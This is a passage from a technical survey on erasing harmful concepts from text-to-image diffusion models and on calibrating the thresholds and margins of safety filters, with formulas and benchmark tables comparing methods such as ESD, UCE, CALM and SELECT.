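$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\big(\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)]\big)\Big\|^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the change that the concept c makes to the original model's prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds this change, and ESD subtracts it, so training adjusts the weights to move predictions away from the concept. At η = 1, the target is as far from the unconditional prediction as the original conditional prediction was, but in the opposite direction. The original experiments on artists' styles used 1,000 updates, η = 1 and the artist's name as the prompt.

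*FlowErase-RL* distinguishes two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which suits erasing a style that users request by name. ESD-u trains the other layers to remove a concept, such as nudity, regardless of the prompt.

### Other routes to the same picture

UCE and ESD both specify the response to listed embeddings. The effect on every other embedding is a by-product, and for UCE it is possible to work it out. Take one erased concept c with anchor c*, no preserved concepts, and the penalty λ. For any other embedding x, the solution becomes

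$$Wx=W_{\text{old}}\Big(x+\frac{c\cdot x}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}\,(c^*-c)\Big).$$

Suppose all embeddings have length one and λ is negligible. The layer then treats c exactly like the anchor. A text whose dot product with c is 0.6 receives 60% of the shift that c receives. A text perpendicular to c receives none, even if it makes the generator draw the same thing as c. Because only the dot product matters, a harmless neighbour and a synonym receive the same shift if both have a dot product of 0.6 with c.

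Adding a list of preserved concepts changes the factor in front of (c* − c) to cᵀM⁻¹x, where M = ccᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λI. This shrinks the shift for texts that resemble the preserved concepts, but it does not extend the edit to synonyms it missed.

ESD has no such formula, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *AEGIS*. They erased "nudity" and compared the model's noise predictions for five related words before and after the erasure. The predictions changed considerably for "nudity" and "naked" but barely changed for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The edited model still generated nudity for 20.4% of the test prompts, even before the prompts were optimised against it.

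Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much erasure must change the model. Let Δ be the squared distance between the original predictions for the concept and for its replacement target. If training reduces the erasing loss to δ < Δ, the prediction for the erased prompt must have moved by a squared distance of at least (√Δ − √δ)². The bound applies only to that prompt, so predictions for its synonyms may stay the same.

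Their remedy replaces the chosen word with a learned vector near the centre of the related terms. They optimise the vector until the original model's prediction for it resembles both the original and the edited model's predictions for the erased word. Using this vector in ESD's target lowered the share from 20.4% to 6.4%. Adding it to AdvUnlearn, an erasure method that trains on adversarial prompts, lowered the share from 15.5% to 1.4%. A central vector covers a compact concept better than an arbitrary word does, but it is still a single point, and concepts such as violence or hate may have no useful centre.

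Ordinary context can also bring back an erased concept. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that after "blood" is erased, a prompt with words like "red", "wound" and "stain" can still produce what look like blood stains. According to *CRCE* (2025), the underlying limitation of ESD is that it targets one concept without considering related ones.

### One subspace for every kind of harm

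The natural response is to list more terms. Whether this works depends on how harm is laid out in the embedding space, and *Keep It CALM* examines this for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 768 dimensions. A language model wrote 30 terms for each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. For a given list of terms, the researchers took the k directions that account for most of the embeddings' variation as its subspace. With orthonormal bases U and V, the overlap of two subspaces is

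$$\text{ov}(U,V)=\frac1k\,\|U^{\top}V\|_F^2,$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and k/768 on average for random ones.

A category's subspace depended on which of its terms were used to calculate it. Subspaces from two separate samples of 5 terms in the same category had an average overlap of 0.34, which rose to 0.56 for samples of 10 and 0.65 for samples of 20. (Two separate samples of 20 cannot come from 30 terms, so the last pair must have shared some terms or come from a longer list.) Harmless categories were only slightly more stable, at 0.37, 0.62 and 0.73. The instability is therefore common to short word lists in general, but it still affects a harmful subspace built from one.

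Different harmful categories had little in common. Their average overlap was 0.028, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. A subspace built from six categories captured a much smaller share of the seventh category's embeddings than of the embeddings from those six, and adding more directions did not close the gap.

The overlap tests subtract each category's average first. They show that the categories vary in different ways, but the averages could still lie in a similar direction from ordinary vocabulary. Another diagnostic suggests they do, since a linear classifier, which uses one direction and a threshold, recognised 94.5% of harmful terms it had not seen in training.

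Recognising a term and removing its meaning are different tasks, though. One direction can be enough to tell "stabbing" from "picnic", yet an embedding moved along that direction may still carry most of what makes the generator draw a knife. To remove all the meaning, a projection has to cover every direction in which the terms vary. *Keep It CALM* counts these directions with the *effective rank*,

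$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_l\sigma_l^2},$$

where the σ_j are the singular values of the centred embeddings. If the variation is spread evenly over r directions, the effective rank is r. It was about 22 for a single category, when 30 centred terms can span at most 29 dimensions, and 187 for all 210 terms together.

These two figures are slightly inconsistent. Under the stated definition, the pooled value can be at most about 160, which is the sum of the seven category values plus six for the differences between the category averages. One of the figures probably comes from a slightly different calculation, but the practical conclusion is the same with 160. A varied list of harmless words would probably have a high effective rank too, so the number measures how much projection would remove and isn't evidence that harm is unusually scattered.

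The linear classifier wrongly flags harmless terms more often when their embeddings are similar to those of harmful terms. It flagged 27.0% of the allowed terms that the researchers collected from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine, and butchery and hunting, compared with 3.4% of general harmless terms. Some of these errors may come from its training, which contrasted harmful terms only with general ones such as "mountain" and "coffee mug". Others are unavoidable because some words have both harmful and harmless uses, and the encoder gives each word one vector, so no boundary can classify both uses correctly. For example, "bleeding" is on the lists for self-harm and emergency medicine, and "skinning" is on the lists for shocking content and butchery.

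Projecting out the pooled subspace did similar damage. Allowed terms near the boundary lost more of their similarity to their original embeddings, and more of their nearest neighbours, than general terms did. Removing more directions made this worse and began to affect general vocabulary too. *Keep It CALM* calls this the *coverage–selectivity trade-off*: a small subspace misses many kinds of harm, while a large one also removes directions needed to represent surgery, boxing and military history.

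### Directions for each category

*Keep It CALM* proposes CALM, a method that pairs every harmful term with a harmless one, such as "overdose" with "medicine", "shooting" with "photography" and "charred body" with "burnt toast". For a prompt with embedding x and a pair with embeddings u (harmful) and b (harmless), all of length one, the margin is x·u − x·b. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score that gives most weight to the largest ones, and selects up to three categories with a positive score. If no category has a positive score, generation continues as usual.

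For a selected category, the average of the differences u − b, rescaled to length one, gives a direction q from harmless to harmful. CALM then changes each token embedding h as little as possible to bring it to the safe side:

$$h^*=h-\max\big(0,\;q\cdot h+0.05\,\|h\|\big)\,q.$$

If a token of length one has q·h = 0.2, CALM subtracts 0.25q from it, which lowers q·h to −0.05. If q·h is already −0.05 or lower, CALM leaves the token unchanged. If a token violates the conditions of several categories, CALM looks for the nearest vector that satisfies all those conditions. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it also removes the part of the guidance that points from harmless to harmful.

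Changing which harmful and harmless examples are paired within a category would not change q, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. q is therefore the direction from the category's harmless centroid to its harmful one, and within each category CALM makes the same simplification as any method with two centroids. Its advantage over a global subspace is that it has seven directions and applies only the relevant ones.

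The table gives the share of nudity attacks that succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as measured by NudeNet. The last two columns are for images generated from ordinary captions.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.5 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 33.6% | 62.7% | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 25.3 | 0.303 |
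| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.4 | 0.308 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 7.6% | 25.9% | 58.1% | 26.9 | 0.300 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.7 | 0.309 |

CALM has the lowest rate on each set (tied on one) and hardly affects ordinary pictures. UCE also stops most Ring-A-Bell attacks, but its pictures match the harmless versions of those prompts less well (0.240, against 0.276 for CALM). In a smaller test on samples of 30 prompts, attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time with one pooled projection and 6.7% with CALM, which supports the criticism of global subspaces. Applying all seven categories to every prompt also gave 6.7%, so the routing, which is meant to spare the rest of the prompt, seems to contribute little to suppression.

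The improvement is smaller but still clear on newer generators. The figures are for Ring-A-Bell prompts, with each model's own text encoder re-encoding the terms.

| Generator | Unprotected | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 69.6% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA 1.5 | 39.2% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

SAFREE has almost no effect on FLUX.1, and even CALM lets through more than 40% of attacks. The match between image and prompt on FLUX.1 also fell, from 0.311 to 0.286.

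Other categories of harm need a different judge, here a vision-language model. On 379 I2P prompts, it found harmful content in 37.8% of the pictures generated without protection and 15.9% of CALM's, averaged over seven categories. With another model as the judge, CALM did about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion combined with Safety-Guided Flow. On a further 20 categories, CALM's rate was 11.5%, compared with 9.0% for a text encoder retrained on the same dataset, a difference of five pictures out of 200 per method.

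The word lists also affect the result. When other language models wrote them, attack success ranged from 1.0% to 7.6% on Ring-A-Bell and from 12.2% to 21.3% on MMA-Diffusion. *Keep It CALM* warns that attackers who know the lists or the routing rule remain a harder problem. Its evidence on selectivity is weaker than its evidence on attacks. The ordinary captions mostly describe everyday scenes, but the diagnostics predict damage to prompts about surgery and boxing. For such prompts, the only evidence supporting the method is embedding measurements and sample pictures.

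*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) splits sexual content into families such as naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses, and averages embeddings only within each family. During sampling, the method locates each family in the picture and steers that region towards the family's own safe counterpart. Prototype-guided erasure also keeps several averages per concept, but applies its correction to the whole picture.

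### Where the erasure stops

Methods that edit weights have the same trade-off, and the choice of anchor affects it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten concepts, including cats, knives and Mickey Mouse, by changing only the type of anchor. In the table, suppression is the relative fall in the model's response to the erased concept, and damage is the relative fall in its response to other concepts.

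| Anchor for "cat", as an example | Suppression | Damage to close neighbours | Damage across a broad set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping ("kitten") | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Visually similar ("lynx") | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Generic or empty ("animal") | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling ("rabbit") | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated ("airplane") | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Unrelated anchors erase the target concept most but also do the most damage to its neighbours. UCE's formula suggests that this is because every affected embedding moves along c* − c, which is a longer step when the anchor is distant. Sibling anchors, which belong to the same parent category but exclude the target's defining features, achieve the most suppression per unit of damage to neighbours, at 6.8 to 1, compared with 5.6 to 1 for unrelated anchors. If the response is a CLIP similarity, as it appears to be from the figures,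 a suppression of 15% is larger than it sounds, because even an unrelated picture and text score well above zero.

SELECT automates the choice of a replacement concept. A language model proposes siblings of the target, and SELECT discards those that share too many associations with it. It then picks the sibling that fits most naturally into sentences where the target usually appears, and adds the next-best siblings to the list of concepts to preserve. For instance, it replaces "cat" with "dog" and preserves raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves.

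Across nine objects, models edited with SELECT still drew the erased object in 0.5% of pictures when prompted with its name and in 7.6% when prompted with synonyms. With the empty prompt as the anchor, the figures were 45.9% and 49.5%. SELECT also protected close neighbours, while the empty-prompt version protected random concepts, so the difference does not come from the anchor alone.

For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". With SPEED, another closed-form method, these anchors reduced NudeNet's detections to 15, from 75 with a generic anchor, but the FID of ordinary pictures worsened from 25.8 to 31.6. SELECT also builds each boundary separately, and one target's siblings may also be targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out the protected siblings when they erased 100 celebrities or styles at once.

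Broad concepts seem harder to erase than narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues copied single cross-attention layers from an erased model into the original and measured how much of the erasure each one produced. On average, one layer accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, compared with 26% for objects and 24% for artistic styles. Within each group, more of the target concept tended to survive when the effect was spread over more layers (correlations between 0.37 and 0.41). The effect was more spread out for "dog" than for "corgi". Comparing the groups directly is less informative because, judging from the figures, a face detector scored the celebrities and CLIP similarity scored the rest.

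Erasing many members of a group can make a model worse at generating the remaining members. Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together, then tested 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested subject.

| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Kept celebrities | Kept objects | FID, ordinary captions |
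|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 1.7% | 15.4% | 3.4% | 52.5% | 21.0 |
| ESD-u | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 34.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 407.6 |
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 73.6% | 47.9% | 18.5 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 18.4 |
| SuPLoRA | 7.5% | 4.2% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 17.9 |

ESD-x removed nearly all the other celebrities along with the 30 it was meant to erase, although its FID looks acceptable. Forget-Me-Not, which suppresses attention to the target, has perfect erasure scores and no NudeNet detections because it produces mostly noise. Kil and colleagues warn that binary detectors often classify such collapsed images as safe.

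Several methods also left the model unable to draw a coherent "person" or "bird" after erasing 30 examples of each. Tu and colleagues' own method, SuPLoRA, groups the targets under such parent concepts. It adds a product AB to each weight matrix, keeps B fixed and trains only A. The rows of B are perpendicular to the main directions of the parent's embeddings, so B maps those directions to zero and training A cannot change the response to them.

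An ablation suggests that most of the gain came from training fewer weights, and only the rest from this construction. The CLIP score for parent concepts was 25.19 with ordinary training of A and B, 26.08 with a fixed random B, and 26.21 with the perpendicular B.

Concepts closely related to the erased one remain difficult to preserve. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) observe that current methods can preserve general scenes but still damage peer concepts, such as Will Smith when Barack Obama is erased. They therefore limit how far an edit may move the target and require the target to keep part of its similarity to a generic concept such as "person".

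Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, trace the damage to what the target shares with its relatives. The vector for Snoopy also encodes features common to cartoon characters, and subtracting all of it weakens Mickey Mouse too. Their method, CARE, edits the cross-attention values during sampling. It replaces the target vector t with

$$d=\Big(\frac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,$$

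where the rows of B are the value vectors of M concepts to keep. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that these concepts have in common, much as M⁻¹ does for UCE's preserved list. A large γ brings back the original direction, and a small one protects the kept concepts more strongly.

With the correction, erasing Snoopy left an FID of 4.4 between the new and original pictures of Mickey Mouse, compared with 5.7 without it and 118 for MACE. Snoopy's CLIP score also fell slightly further with the correction. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey remained more recognisable with the correction, with a CLIP score of 22.6 compared with 19.9 without it. The correction partly protects a target that shares much of its vector with the kept characters.

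## Choosing thresholds and margins

A filter always needs a threshold, and so do many ways of steering a sampler, but concept erasure often works without one. A lower threshold catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones.

The Stable Diffusion checker uses thresholds set by hand, a quick method that gives no estimate of how often the filter errs. With labelled examples, a developer can measure the errors for every candidate threshold τ. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful examples that score above τ, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless examples that also score above τ. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the developer chooses a threshold by picking a point on it.

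The best threshold τ depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harm is. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and one output in 1,000 is harmful. Lowering τ is worthwhile as long as the detection rate rises by at least one percentage point for each point added to the false-alarm rate. If harm is ten times rarer, the detection rate has to rise by at least ten points for each point added.

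A classifier's output probability can't replace this curve. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, and found that some of the best at ranking texts gave unreliable probabilities. For example, Qwen3Guard made many more errors at confidence above 90% than the better-calibrated LLaDA-Guard.

### Rare harm and many reference points

A filter with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong about nearly everything it blocks if harmful outputs are rare. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter detects 95% of harmful outputs with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 3% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, or 2,997. Only 95 of the 3,092 blocked outputs, about 3%, are harmful.

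On a test set like UnsafeBench, where 40% of the pictures are unsafe, about 95% of the pictures the same filter blocked would be unsafe. Precision and F1 therefore don't carry over from a benchmark to a deployed generator. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocked outputs to be harmful.

False alarms also add up across reference points. If each of 17 reference points wrongly fires on 0.5% of harmless inputs, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless inputs that trigger at least one is

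$$1-(1-0.005)^{17}\approx 8.2\%.$$

If each of the Stable Diffusion checker's 17 concepts wrongly flags 0.5% of inputs, the checker's total false positive rate could range from 0.5%, if they all flag the same inputs, to 8.5%, if no two flag the same one. The concepts are all sexual, so their errors probably overlap heavily. Errors from a bank of prototypes for seven kinds of harm may be closer to independent. A developer can avoid guessing the overlap by calibrating a single score for the whole filter, the largest amount by which any similarity exceeds its own threshold.

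### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from a target error rate. Suppose a filter should miss at most a fraction δ of harmful outputs. The developer fixes the encoder, the reference points and the scoring function, then collects n harmful examples that were not used to design them and computes their scores. Let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of the n scores, and the filter blocks every output that scores τ or more.

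With 99 harmful pictures and δ = 5%, k is 5, so τ is the fifth-lowest score. If a new harmful picture comes from the same source as these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the others, which puts it in one of the bottom five places. In general,

$$P(s_{\text{new}}<\tau)\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\delta.$$

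Because k must be at least 1, the method needs n ≥ 1/δ − 1 examples. That is 49 harmful pictures for a miss rate of 2%, and 999 for 0.1%.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any encoder. But it assumes that the old and new examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

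The same procedure can limit false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates phishing classifiers on legitimate messages only, so that at most a chosen share of such messages triggers an action. According to the paper, calibration doesn't improve the ordering of the scores. One threshold can meet a target for misses or a target for false alarms, but it can meet both only if the scores separate phishing from legitimate messages well enough.

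### What a weak encoder costs

When the miss rate is fixed, a poor encoder leads to more false alarms. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball past a block that appears only in the camera image. A filter checks each planned push, and if it rejects one, the ball brakes.

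They compared three encoders. The first comes from the planner's *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next, and was trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same model trained with safety labels as an extra task. The third is a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Each filter combined a conformal threshold with a small classifier on top of the encoder.

| Safe actions refused, by target miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
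|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 66.8% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| World model with safety labels | 64.3% | 42.7% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 28.0% | 20.5% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

At 2%, the separate encoder halves the refusals. The planner then reached its goal in 72% of the attempts where that was possible, the same as with no filter. The rates for the other two were 39% and 32%. The encoder trained without safety labels is the closest counterpart to a frozen CLIP, although navigating a maze is very different from generating images.

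A designer can compare encoders before training any classifier. Mootz and colleagues group similar embeddings and actions into cells and measure the *overlap*, the fraction of safe examples that fall in a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that gives one answer per cell and catches every unsafe example must refuse at least this fraction of the safe ones. The overlap was 96% to 97% for the world model without labels and 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. It shrinks as the cells get smaller, so encoders are comparable only at the same resolution. A designer could do the same count for CLIP with labelled pictures and their embeddings.

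### What the guarantee does not cover

The bound holds only on average over all harmful cases. The filter on the world model without labels missed 1.8% of all hazards, close to its target of 2%, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Its encoder had kept almost no information about the block. Each of 600 pairs of scenes differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

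An image filter can fail in the same way. If 90% of the calibration pictures show bloodshed and 10% show riots, a filter that misses half of the riots and none of the bloodshed meets a 5% target for missed pictures. A developer who cares about each kind of picture has to calibrate on each separately, which takes more examples.

The bound also averages over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a 5% target, the filter's true miss rate has a standard deviation across calibration sets of about 2 percentage points with 99 examples and about 0.7 with 999. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), which tries to certify photographs as not AI-generated, accounts for this variation by reporting a confidence bound for each threshold and drawing more samples until the bound is tight enough.

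What the bound averages over can differ between systems that use similar language. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of *all* actions that are both harmful and executed. It picks the largest τ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\Big)\le\alpha,$$

where L_i is 1 if action i is harmful and scores low enough to run, and 0 otherwise. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a limit of α = 1% allows the agent to execute everything. The target has to be well below the natural rate of harm before it has any effect.

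*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) limits how often a safeguard interferes with text that was already safe. If the score doesn't separate safe from harmful text well, meeting this limit requires a more lenient threshold, so the user sees few interruptions but more harmful text gets through.

### When outputs shift or adapt

Exchangeability fails once new outputs come from a different source than the calibration set. Suppose a threshold allows 5% misses on familiar kinds of harm, and 10% of new harmful outputs are of a kind that the calibration set lacked. If all of that 10% are missed, the miss rate can reach 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. This mismatch can come from a new generator, a new trend in prompts, or the wrong calibration data. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 49,000 ordinary outputs to collect 49 harmful examples, and will be tempted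 to use benchmark prompts instead. The bound then applies to the benchmark and may not hold for outputs in deployment.

Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending this to actions proposed by a planner for future work. They also mention a variant that keeps adjusting the threshold during use and bounds the long-run average error. This variant needs feedback on past decisions, which a filter for generated pictures would have to get from users or reviewers.

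*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses conformal calibration to set a threshold on a robot's uncertainty score that few familiar situations exceed. The method treats any situation above the threshold as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the robot will recognise every new situation.

Adaptation is harder to deal with. If each independent attempt at a harmful picture has a 5% chance of passing, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, even though the error rate per attempt hasn't changed. An optimiser is a bigger problem because it changes the picture until the score is low. If guidance has moved every output below τ, a filter with the same score and threshold passes all of them, whatever they show. A final check after guidance should therefore use a different score,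 calibrated on guided outputs.

Frames from one video, or steps of one robot run, are not independent draws either. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), which sets thresholds on embedding distances, therefore gives each run a single score. The score is the largest distance from the reference embedding among the frames in which a condition truly holds. With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting threshold detects the condition in every frame of a new run where it holds.

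### Margins in guidance

A filter can simply cut at τ. Guidance needs some room, because the sampler scores an estimate of the picture and later steps can move the score back up. A common way to provide it is a squared hinge penalty with margin m:

$$P(s)=\max\big(0,\;s-(\tau-m)\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero while the score s is more than m below the threshold τ. Above that point it grows, slowly at first and then faster, and it keeps growing past the threshold. Its slope is 2·max(0, s − τ + m). With τ = 0.19 and m = 0.03, a picture that scores 0.15 gets no penalty. The slope is 0.02 at a score of 0.17, 0.06 at the threshold and 0.18 at 0.25.

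The margin also compensates for the pull of the prompt. Suppose the prompt pushes the score up with constant strength g and the penalty has weight λ. The score settles where the two forces cancel:

$$2\lambda(s-\tau+m)=g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\tau-m+\frac{g}{2\lambda}.$$

The sample ends outside the forbidden region only if the margin m is at least g/(2λ), which is 0.025 for g = 0.1 and λ = 2. With no margin, the sample always settles slightly inside the region, because a squared hinge has almost no slope just above τ. The unsquared hinge of Sakurai and colleagues has its full slope as soon as the score exceeds τ and no slope below it.

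A larger margin m affects more harmless pictures. An unrelated picture and caption score about 0.15 in the CLIP measurements reported earlier, so a penalty that starts at 0.16 will act on many pictures unrelated to the ban. One way to choose m is to run the sampler on a few hundred prompts, record how much the score rises between the last correction and the finished picture, and set m to a high percentile of those rises.

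### How published methods set their values

Kirchhof and colleagues describe the most systematic procedure, which they used to choose the radius for sparse repellency. They generated a batch of pictures without repellency, measured the distances between the pictures' compressed codes, and tested 16 radii from zero to twice the median distance. The chosen radii range from 20 for Latent Diffusion to 200 for Stable Diffusion 3 because the codes have different sizes. They used a radius of 60 to prevent near-copies of training pictures.

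They also report that variety increases as the radius grows, but fidelity to real pictures eventually drops, with a favourable range in between. The drop in fidelity varies between generators. On a set of web captions, *precision* (the share of generated pictures that look like real ones) barely changed for Latent Diffusion, from 0.559 to 0.551, but fell from 0.313 to 0.211 for Stable Diffusion 3. For some generators, they multiplied the correction by 1.6, which works like a margin that depends on depth. An estimate 10 units inside the ball lands 6 units outside it, and one that is 1 unit inside lands 0.6 outside.

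*Keep It CALM* sets its margin to 0.05 times the length of each token's embedding. Scaling by length makes the test depend only on direction, so a token passes if its angle to the harmful direction is at least about 93 degrees. A fixed margin would require a larger angle for short vectors than for long ones. The ablations vary the word lists, the routing and the denoising steps, but not the 0.05 factor. Removing the text correction altogether raised attack success from 6.7% to 28.9% in a small test, but this doesn't show how large the margin should be.

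Cai and colleagues do not report the threshold τ that decides whether a prompt matches a prototype, or any test of different values. Unrelated captions have an average cosine of about 0.5 in CLIP, so a τ well below 0.5 could trigger the guidance for most prompts, while a high τ would fail to trigger it for paraphrases. Their prototype results therefore depend on a value that readers cannot check. STG is an exception among the guidance methods, as Na and colleagues tested three thresholds and found that small changes had a large effect on safety.

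The closest example of conformal calibration applied to an embedding-defined ban is *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper in which a user forbids an outcome by supplying an image of it. The robot avoids states whose embeddings have a cosine with the image's embedding above a threshold. *AnySafe* calibrates this threshold on the cosines of image pairs that count as similar for safety purposes. In a test with a robot arm sweeping objects across a table, lowering the allowed miss rate from 10% to 1% made the robot keep the objects farther from the forbidden area.

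Raw similarity worked poorly for this. In a driving simulation, the filter's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe states) rose from 75.5% with raw embeddings to 94.2% after Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network to make similarity reflect distance to the forbidden place. Raw embeddings from the frozen image encoder DINOv2 were also ineffective with the robot arm. The conformal guarantee covers only the similarity score, but the robot acts on a second learned function, which predicts whether it can still avoid the forbidden state. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this function's errors are small.

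### Embedding units and visible change

The driving test by Agrawal and colleagues also shows why units matter. They calibrated thresholds for forbidden circles with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, then added a margin of 0.1 to each threshold. The vehicle's closest approach averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 metres. They describe these distances as above the radius plus the margin, but all three are below those sums, which are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The margin is in cosine units, so adding it to a distance in metres has no clear meaning. This was a favourable case, because they had trained the similarity to follow distance.

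For CLIP, a margin of m in the score protects against a given change in the picture only if the score cannot change too fast. Suppose there is a constant L such that

$$|s(x)-s(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all pictures x and x′. A picture that scores τ − m then stays at or below the threshold under any change of size m/L or less. Without a known and reasonably small L, the margin says nothing about pixels. With the slope assumed in the earlier example of an unnoticeable change, a margin of 0.03 disappears if every pixel value changes by 0.004 in the worst direction. That is about one brightness level out of 255.

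A large difference in meaning can also produce only a small difference in the embedding, which is just as serious for safety. In one version of CLIP, a caption and a copy with the attributes of two objects swapped have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, so a margin wide enough to cover such swaps would also cover many harmless neighbours.

### Changing the encoder

Thresholds and margins apply only to the encoder they were chosen for, including its preprocessing. Suppose a developer installs a new version of CLIP with the same number of embedding dimensions but keeps the stored reference vectors. Contrastive training determines the angles between embeddings but not the orientation of the whole space, so the old vectors may point in arbitrary directions relative to the new ones. In 768 dimensions, the cosines of such vectors vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.036. Hardly any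 picture would reach the threshold of 0.19, so the filter would block almost nothing, and no error message would reveal the problem.

When the encoder changes, encoding the phrases again corrects the directions but leaves the scale of the distances uncertain. In *Keep It CALM*, projection disturbed unsafe terms the most with all three text encoders, but by different amounts. A general finding may therefore hold with a new encoder even though every number attached to it needs recalculating. The developer should keep the labelled calibration pictures, since their old embeddings can't be used with a new encoder.

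A new generator also requires calibration, even with the same encoder. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* sets a separate threshold for each known generator so that at most 1% of that generator's pictures pass as real. Adding a generator requires drawing new samples and computing one more threshold, with no retraining.

### Who labels the pictures

Every calibration and benchmark needs a person or a program to label harmful pictures. Many researchers use Q16, which runs on CLIP. Kil and colleagues specify ViT-L/14, the same type of CLIP that the Stable Diffusion checker uses. Cai and colleagues build their prototypes with CLIP and use Q16 to grade the result. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses ViT-L/14 directly to judge whether an erased object is still in the picture.

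As with SafeDiffusion-R1, a CLIP-based judge may miss the same pictures as the safeguard. Suppose 100 of a protected generator's 1,000 outputs are still harmful. A judge that detects 70% of harmful pictures, and whose errors are unrelated to the safeguard's, flags 70 of them, for a reported rate of 7%. A CLIP-based judge might detect only 20% of them, perhaps because CLIP represents their harm poorly, which would also explain why the CLIP-based objective missed them. The reported rate would then be 2%, and the comparison with the unprotected generator would exaggerate the improvement.

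Label errors carry over into conformal thresholds too. Q16 misses 31% of the hateful pictures in UnsafeBench. A developer who uses it to select calibration examples gets a 5% bound on the filter's miss rate only for the hateful pictures that Q16 detects. The filter may miss all the others, so its total miss rate could reach about 34%.

Detectors independent of CLIP also have problems, including the choice of threshold. *Beyond Text Prompts* uses NudeNet at a confidence threshold of 0.6 and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. Kil and colleagues use 0.8 because NudeNet produces many false alarms at lower thresholds. In *Keep It CALM*, a vision-language model grades each picture 0, 1 or 2 for each kind of harm, and even a 1, which means weak or ambiguous evidence, counts as harmful.

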